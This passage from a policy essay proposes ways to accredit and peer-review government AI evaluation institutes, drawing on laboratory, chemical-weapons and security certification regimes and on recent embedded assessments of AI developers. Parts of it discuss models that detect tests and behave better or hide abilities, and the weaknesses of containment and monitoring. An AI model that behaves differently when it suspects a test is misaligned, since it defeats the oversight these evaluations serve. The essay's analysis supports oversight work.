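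The department did not reject accreditation altogether. It thought firms might start by having their management systems certified, and noted that UKAS, the national accreditation service, was running a pilot for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. The government that wrote the roadmap has since left office.

Singapore had the same shortage of standards but drew the opposite conclusion. The foundation argues that accrediting firms will help settle what good testing looks like. This seems a reasonable bet for narrow tests of chatbots with yearly renewal, since finished standards could take years and customers are already buying tests. But the British worry still applies, because a customer who sees five accredited firms may assume they would all find the same faults, and the foundation's criteria do not require anyone to check whether they would.

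### Who chooses the auditor and how deeply it looks

In the United States, the debate is more about auditors of AI developers than about testers of chatbots. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Their voluntary commitments include bringing in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the companies' safeguards work.

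Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise but receive very different amounts of scrutiny. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. It also covers conflicts that checks on competence would miss, such as when an expert firm helps a developer design its safeguards and is then asked to judge them.

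The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Assigning auditors would address a weakness of the Common Criteria, under which vendors usually choose and pay their own laboratories. An auditor that did not depend on a developer for its next contract would have less to lose by reporting problems. This arrangement would give the clearinghouse a lot of power, so someone would have to check that it did not assign lenient auditors to well-connected companies.

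In January 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed four assurance levels for AI audits, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers who know an audit's level can judge how much it could have detected, which they can't do if they know only that an audit took place. ANAB's visits to the Washington forensic laboratory, for example, would have deserved a low level because they depended so heavily on what managers chose to show.

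Nvidia's in-house inspection laboratory gained accreditation in June 2026. An accreditor can establish that a company's inspectors are skilled and follow sound procedures, but they are not fully independent because they still work for the company. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, allowed for this by setting different conditions for in-house bodies and for those independent of the parties involved. A customer could then accept an in-house inspector's technical findings but look elsewhere for a neutral verdict on the parent company's products.

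State AI evaluators need a similar distinction. Unlike OpenAI's own testers, AISI is independent of OpenAI, but it is not independent of British ministers. A certificate that simply called it "independent" would hide its relationship with ministers, which readers most need to know about.

### Whether states hold themselves to the same criteria

IMDA, a Singapore government agency, develops testing guides, and its subsidiary accredits testing firms. According to Chee, Singapore's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies consulted on the latest guide, which covers AI agents. The institute itself would have trouble applying for accreditation, because the programme is for companies selling a service and examines their finances and business activity.

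The British roadmap likewise discusses accreditation only for assurance firms. It mentions AISI as a source of research on security risks and as a partner in trials of secure ways to give evaluators access to models, but does not suggest accrediting it. The White House accord, the draft US bill on certifying private auditors and the EU's conflict-of-interest rules for appointed experts all leave out government testers. A state evaluator could still seek accreditation voluntarily, but there is no public sign that AISI or CAISI has done so.

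Governments already hold their own laboratories in older fields to outside standards, including Porton Down, the national measurement institutes and the American pathogen laboratories. This is the best argument for treating AI evaluators the same way, because it shows that governments accept that a result is not correct just because a public laboratory produced it.

Errors by a state body also have greater consequences. A bad private test may mislead one customer, but an EU evaluation can help take a model off the market, and a government test that misses a capability may leave ministers unprepared for an attack. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo argued that outside testers provide independence and help organisations find their blind spots. She was talking about companies' AI agents, but government testers can have blind spots too, such as AISI's unexamined decision on internet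 access.

Common criteria would also reveal political ties. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described the US centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department, which is hard to reconcile with the request that its staff report informally to the White House. Desai wants private assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work. The equivalent for a state evaluator would be to disclose who can instruct its staff and who sees a report before publication.

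Few organisations other than government testing bodies receive unreleased models with the safeguards removed. Officials could object that an accreditor would therefore have trouble finding assessors who had done similar work, and that developers might share less if more outsiders could see their models. These are serious practical problems, but they affect some checks more than others. Assessors do not need an unreleased model to examine staff training, sample old transcripts or watch the team test a public model, and they need developers' consent only for records that contain the developers' secrets.

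National security is a stronger objection to publishing an assessment than to having one. Some assessors would need clearances, and a detailed scope of accreditation might reveal which attacks a government can test for. Prepared samples like the OPCW's would avoid both problems but leave classified tests unexamined. The government could also let cleared outsiders assess those tests, as the Federation of American Scientists has suggested for the American benchmark.

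The hardest objection to answer is that the testing methods are too new. According to UK AISI, even the Network still had open questions in July about how to evaluate agents. An accreditor that wrote detailed rules now might entrench a poor method or, as the British department feared, suggest a consensus that does not exist. Evaluators might then spend their time satisfying the rules instead of improving the tests.

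But this objection should also apply to private firms, and Singapore has accredited five. It is also weaker against ISO/IEC 17025 than against a fixed list of tests, because that standard lets a laboratory develop its own methods if it can show they work. Keeping complete records, validating software and declaring conflicts of interest are not new practices. AISI could seek accreditation for its simpler automated tests first and leave open-ended elicitation out of scope. The certificate would have to include a prominent note of that omission.

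## What the cases share and how a check on AI institutes could work

Accrediting AISI's simpler automated tests would leave its riskiest work unexamined, including open-ended elicitation and anything classified. Several of the older regimes examine more of this kind of work, and they differ a lot in how much they require a laboratory to reveal.

| Regime | Who checks | What they examine | What stays secret | What they publish | What follows failure |
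|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | Assessors from an accreditation body | Staff, methods, records and some demonstrations | Customers' information | The scope of accreditation | Corrections, suspension or withdrawal |
| National measurement institutes | Institutes of the same kind | Results on shared items, capability claims and quality systems | Very little | Named results with uncertainties | The institute should revise its claims |
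| Chemical weapons analysis | The OPCW, with one laboratory preparing samples and another assessing reports | Identification of unknown chemicals | Defence research, and who analyses real cases | Every laboratory's grade and lost points | No real samples until grades recover |
| Common Criteria | Certifiers from other countries | How an agency supervised a real product evaluation | The evaluation files and the assessors' report | Whether the agency may issue certificates | Other members do not recognise its certificates |
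| US pathogen laboratories | Government inspectors with legal powers | Buildings, safety plans, training and stocks | Locations, germs held and individual violations | Totals for the whole programme | Suspension, fines or criminal referral |
| Nuclear site security | Foreign specialists whom the host invites | Laws, procedures and the sites the host selects | The report, unless the host releases it | Usually only that a mission took place | Advice that the host may ignore |

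In most of the checks that exposed errors, someone produced a new result. Measurement institutes compared their kilograms, a customer tested Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax, and outside examiners re-examined the Washington cartridge cases. Earlier inspectors at Dugway and in Washington had relied largely on what the laboratories showed them.

Secrecy was less of an obstacle than one might expect. The OPCW could publish every grade because its test cases were invented. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when reviewers examine real work: Common Criteria assessors and nuclear security teams do this, and they mostly keep their findings private.

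A checker's influence depends on what it can withhold from the body it checks. The OPCW can withhold samples from a laboratory, and the CDC can deny a laboratory permission to keep anthrax. A government AI testing body needs money from its own government and models from developers, and its foreign peers control neither. Those peers could refuse to rely on its results, but this would matter only if their governments had been relying on the results.

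### Proposals so far

Published proposals each cover part of the problem. METR's planned review of AISI concerns one incident, and the outside assessors Mingyan Liu proposes would mainly test models. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse and the recommendations of Thurnherr and colleagues are mainly about private auditors.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, intends to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A state institute could similarly disclose, for its own evaluations, who funded the work, what access it had and who could change the report. This would be useful and take little effort, but readers would still rely on the institute's description of itself.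 There appears to be no public plan for regular, technically skilled review of a state AI evaluator.

### A scheme built from the cases

The scheme below is built from the older regimes, and no government has adopted it. It combines five checks because each regime alone would miss something important in an AI institute.

The institute would first publish its scope, meaning which kinds of test reviewers have examined and which they have not. An entry might read "AI agents attacking simulated networks, automated scoring only". For classified work, the institute could give a broad category and say whether cleared reviewers had seen it. The exclusions need to be as prominent as the tests examined, because the Washington laboratory's leaders used a general claim of accreditation to deflect specific complaints.

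Several institutes would then test the same open-weight model on surrogate tasks, and an organiser would score the institutes. An open-weight model lets every institute download identical weights, and nobody needs a developer's permission to discuss the results. As in the OPCW's tests, one institute could prepare the tasks and another could grade the answers, and neither would be tested in that round.

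Finding suitable tasks takes some work. For the Network's July 2025 exercise, Seah and colleagues took tasks from seven public collections, and Kenya's institute wrote more. They had to turn some chat questions into instructions for agents because few ready-made agent tests existed. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but this matters less for comparing testers than for measuring the model, because all the testers have the same model. Institutes could still rehearse on public tasks, so the organiser should write at least some new ones.

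The comparison should have two rounds. In the first, every institute would use the same prompts, tools, token budget and grader, and the results ought to agree. In the second, each institute would try to get the best performance it could, and the results might well differ. The November 2024 pilot mixed these two approaches on SQuAD2.0, which is why its 9-point gap was so hard to interpret.

Good scores on harmless tasks are weak evidence of how an institute evaluates a real model shortly before release. A few peers with security clearance would therefore follow one real evaluation from the risk model to the final report. The closest precedent is the Common Criteria's shadow certification, but this review would differ in two ways. The peers would choose the evaluation from a complete list, so that the institute could not select its best work for review. They would also read a random sample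 of transcripts and rerun some of the tasks, rather than judge only whether the paperwork was convincing.

Security specialists would review safety separately, because fellow evaluators might have accepted AISI's open internet access in July. This review should be compulsory, and the reviewers should be able to stop a test. A government could give the job to a regulator that runs no AI tests of its own, as Britain did for pathogens when it chose the Health and Safety Executive.

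AISI now says that staff must actively justify giving an agent internet access, so such a reviewer can ask for the written justification. AISI also says that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. To check this, the reviewer could run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address from inside the test environment, and time how long it takes anyone to notice. In July, AISI took about three days to notice. The test would not reveal attack code or require an unreleased model.

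Finally, the reviewers would write a full report for people with clearances and a public version with the same conclusions. The public version would state what the reviewers examined, how uncertain they were, which topics they had to leave out and whether any conclusion depended on the missing material. Companies have recently tried something similar with their own assessors.

### A worked comparison of three institutes

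Suppose institutes A, B and C test the same model with 300 attempts each, and the agent succeeds in 50, 52 and 62 per cent of them. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a success rate p from n attempts is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives about 2.9 percentage points for A and B and 2.8 for C. The mean of A and B is 51 per cent, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. Using the same E_n score as measurement institutes do, with expanded uncertainties of two standard errors, C's result against that mean is

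E_n = (62 − 51) ÷ (2 × √(2.8² + 2.0²)) ≈ 1.6

The usual limit is 1, so C disagrees with the other two.

But suppose that each institute had used 30 tasks of its own and attempted each one ten times. Ten attempts at an easy task will mostly succeed and ten at a hard one will mostly fail, so they tell the institute less than ten attempts at different tasks would. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation, ρ. A value of 0.3 means that differences in difficulty between tasks account for 30 per cent of the variation in outcomes. With m attempts per task, the standard error grows by a factor of

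√(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = √(1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 1.9

Each institute's 300 attempts then count as only about 81 independent ones (300 ÷ 3.7). E_n falls to about 0.8, so the results no longer count as disagreeing. C may just have drawn easier tasks by chance, but an organiser who ignored the repetition would have sent it looking for a fault.

If all three institutes use the same 30 tasks, the organiser should compare their results in pairs, subtracting one institute's success rate from another's on each task and averaging the 30 differences. This cancels out most of the variation in task difficulty. In the ideal case, where difficulty varies across tasks in exactly the same way for every institute, only the randomness between attempts remains. The standard errors then shrink to about 0.84 (√0.7) of their original size, and C's E_n against the mean of A and B rises to about 1.9.

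The same three scores can therefore give an E_n of 0.8 or 1.9, depending on whether the institutes shared their tasks. Real differences will be less consistent, because C's methods may help on some tasks and hurt on others, so the organiser should estimate the uncertainty from the actual spread of the 30 differences. If that spread has a standard deviation below about 30 points, C's 11-point lead over the other two is still outside the limit (11 × √30 ÷ 2 ≈ 30). The result would apply only to tasks like these 30, and a comparison on biology questions could give quite a different result.

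C could have a high E_n because it tested the model better than A and B did, or because it made a mistake. The score of a model that tries its best is a lower bound on what it can do, so C may have written better prompts and come closest to the truth. In that case, treating the mean of A and B as correct would penalise the most skilful tester. But C might instead have got a high score by using a lenient grader, refining its prompts on the scored tasks or letting the agent look up the answers.

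The organiser can distinguish between these explanations by having A run C's set-up on fresh tasks, with a strict common grader and no access to the answers. If A's score rises to about 62 per cent, C was probably better at elicitation. If it stays near 50 per cent, something in how C ran or graded the test needs explaining. In the fixed-settings round, where nobody is trying to improve the model's performance, an unexpectedly high score is as suspicious as a low one.

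### Proving that nobody changed the plan

An institute might write a sound test plan and then change it after seeing the results, perhaps by lowering the number of successes a model needs to be judged capable. Publishing the plan beforehand would prevent this but might reveal a dangerous test. A cryptographic hash lets the institute commit to a plan without showing it to anyone.

SHA-256, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string.

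The institute would add a salt, a secret 256-bit random number, to the protocol before hashing it, which would make guessing the protocol infeasible. Without the salt, an outsider who knew the institute's usual template could hash every likely version and look for a match. If the only unknowns were the number of attempts and the pass mark, and each could be anything from 1 to 1,000, there would be a million versions, which an ordinary computer could hash within seconds.

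Before the test, the institute would publish the hash and give a copy to an outside body so that nobody could backdate it. Afterwards, a cleared reviewer would receive the protocol and the salt, recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the protocol is the one the institute committed to. The reviewer could confirm this publicly without releasing any of the test.

An institute such as AISI, which finalizes its prompts only after it has the model, could publish one hash for the original plan and another for the prompts just before the scored attempts begin. If it also hashed each section of the protocol with a separate salt, it could later publish the harmless sections and prove that they were part of the original, while keeping the dangerous ones secret.

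A matching hash does not show that a test plan was good. If AISI had hashed its plan for the July tests, including the open internet access and any faulty prompts, the hashes would still have matched afterwards. A match also does not show that staff followed the plan, so the reviewer still needs the transcripts, which the institute could hash as soon as the test ended. An institute could also commit to ten protocols and reveal only the most convenient one. To prevent this, it should number its commitments and account for all of them, including those for tests it abandoned.

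### The terms companies gave outside assessors

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their offices. The companies' terms are a useful precedent because a company deciding what to show an assessor faces some of the same choices as a state institute deciding what to show a peer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some of the information behind its safety work was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company would give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

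Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to redact some sensitive information. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, the safety laboratory Apollo Research, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted further terms and thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

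| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks on its first assessment of this kind | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data and records, and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many old transcripts |
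| Limits on publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |

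In its first results under such terms, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

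METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing. But they cannot check METR's reasoning about the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who distrusted METR would have little reason to change their mind.

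The same work also shows why reviewers should see both versions of a two-level report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and it said the true overall figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

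A reader of the public version could easily have thought that the threshold was further away than Anthropic's own staff believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models concerned had posed low risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could correct the public version because it had read the private one. A peer reviewing a state institute should likewise compare the institute's report to ministers with its public report, and say if the public one sounds more certain.

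OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

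Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a restriction that would be especially harmful in a state institute. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. In the McLeod case, managers at the Washington laboratory concealed two examiners' dissent, and a similar rule would have let those managers decide whether a reviewer could report it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. A state institute's reviewers should also be able to interview staff in confidence and report a disagreement without naming the people involved.

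Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also suit state evaluators poorly, because much of their most important work concerns unreleased models. Delaying publication until release would protect the developer without hiding the findings permanently. A model that a company never releases would need a different rule, perhaps a report on the evaluator's conduct that omits the model's name and scores.

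Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes about access to the same committee. For a state institute, the equivalent should be a body outside the ministry that reviewers could turn to if ministers tried to redact a criticism on weak grounds. In Britain it could be Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members already see classified material, although Parliament might have to extend the committee's remit.

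These pilots are recent, and OpenAI's have not produced results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nightingale's researchers thought the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain why may be the most valuable term in the agreement.

### No agreed true value and methods that age quickly

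In the fixed-settings round, the model's weights, prompts and tools are fixed, so it has a definite success rate on a given set of tasks. The organiser could estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point by running the set-up 10,000 times. For this round, that weakens the objection that nobody knows everything a new AI model can do, whereas a chemist who spikes a soil sample knows what is in it.

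To test elicitation, the organiser could plant a skill in an open-weight model, for example by training it to solve a made-up cipher only when the prompt takes a certain form, and then see which institutes find the skill. The organiser would know the skill was there, much as the OPCW's preparers know what they put in the water. A planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one a model picks up in ordinary training, so finding it would be good evidence of careful searching but weaker evidence of how well an institute would do with real models.

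A comparison of AI institutes would also need to be faster than the 2024 kilogram comparison, which took well over a year. In that time, an AI institute might replace its models, tools and much of its staff. The OPCW's 15-day deadline for reports is a better example to follow. Even during a three-month comparison, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would grow by about 50% at the recent rate of doubling every five months (2^(3/5) ≈ 1.5).

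Institutes can reduce this problem by repeating the comparison every year with a current open-weight model. Reviewers should also focus on practices that stay useful when the tests change, such as checking that tasks are solvable and keeping separate tasks for tuning. Last year's score would still be weak evidence that an institute can bring out the full abilities of a new kind of agent, so the published scope should give the date of the last comparison beside every entry.

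Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She wanted companies to make their evidence public so that standards could develop. Her argument is persuasive for a verdict such as "the risk is acceptable", which the scheme does not ask reviewers to give, but much less so for containment or record-keeping, which other fields know how to inspect. It is also a good reason to keep the secret part of any review small, because researchers cannot improve a method that they never see.

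### Models that suspect a test

Unlike an object being weighed, an AI model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a model will act in ordinary use as it did in a test.

This is worse than ordinary measurement error because every institute may share it. If a model recognises all their tests and behaves well during them, the results will agree closely and E_n will stay near zero. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of tests among the limits of examining only the finished model shortly before release. Another limit is that some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.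 State evaluators often receive only a nearly finished model, so a result could be falsely reassuring even if peers found that the institute had tested the model competently.

The scheme can only partly deal with this. Comparisons of ability are probably less vulnerable than tests of good behaviour, since a model that detects a test will often still try to solve the problem, though it might deliberately hide an ability. Peers could require an institute to report how often a model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether the model behaved differently when it did. A fall in that rate would not necessarily mean that the model was detecting fewer tests, because it might have stopped mentioning them. Peers could also compare test transcripts with records of real use, if the developer agreed to share them.

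For the models most likely to detect testing, the honest public statement may be that the institute saw no bad behaviour but does not know how they act when they detect no test. Reviewers should treat a more confident conclusion as a fault in the report.

### A small profession and rival governments

Few people can judge an AI evaluation, and many of them know each other. Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argued that accounting rules would treat some such ties as conflicts of interest, that METR had too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had granted METR.

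METR's later disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold suggests that friendly reviewers can still publish unwelcome findings, but it does not resolve Gyges's point about authority. Reviewers of a state institute should have access that the institute cannot withdraw during a review, and ideally the law should guarantee that access.

The shortage of people may be less serious than it looks. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 × 11). If each of the Network's ten members had a review of that size every two years, the peers would need about 140 person-weeks a year in total, or roughly three full-time staff. Hosting a review would also be a modest burden for an institute with 100 technical staff, if its staff spent a similar amount of time on it. The main difficulty is finding reviewers who each have clearances, the right skills and no close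 ties.

It would be easier to find independent reviewers if they did not all have to be AI evaluators. Statisticians can judge the uncertainties, security engineers can inspect containment, and auditors can compare drafts with published reports. Only judging elicitation requires an AI evaluator. That person should declare friendships and past employers, and should not come from an institute that the host will review next.

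Governments that compete in AI may refuse to cooperate at all. An institute that reveals its best elicitation methods could help a rival draw more capability from its own models, including for cyberattacks. A member could also use a review to embarrass another country. NIST's description of the Network as a place to advance American interests will worry some governments.

The OPCW has shown that governments that deeply distrust one another will accept the same test samples and marking. A similarly wide group, perhaps including China, could compare results on surrogate tasks and publish the scores. Institutes there could keep their prompts private, and the organiser could ask a neutral laboratory to rerun any surprising result. Real evaluations would have to stay within a smaller group of allies, as recognition of some of the most demanding Common Criteria certificates has.

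Reviews by allies would probably convince other allies but few others. The US government could also object to British reviewers seeing its classified benchmark, as it withheld models from AISI in September. In that case, American reviewers with security clearances who answered to Congress would be a reasonable substitute. They would be less independent of the government than foreign reviewers, but they could rerun the tests, which no outsider can do now.
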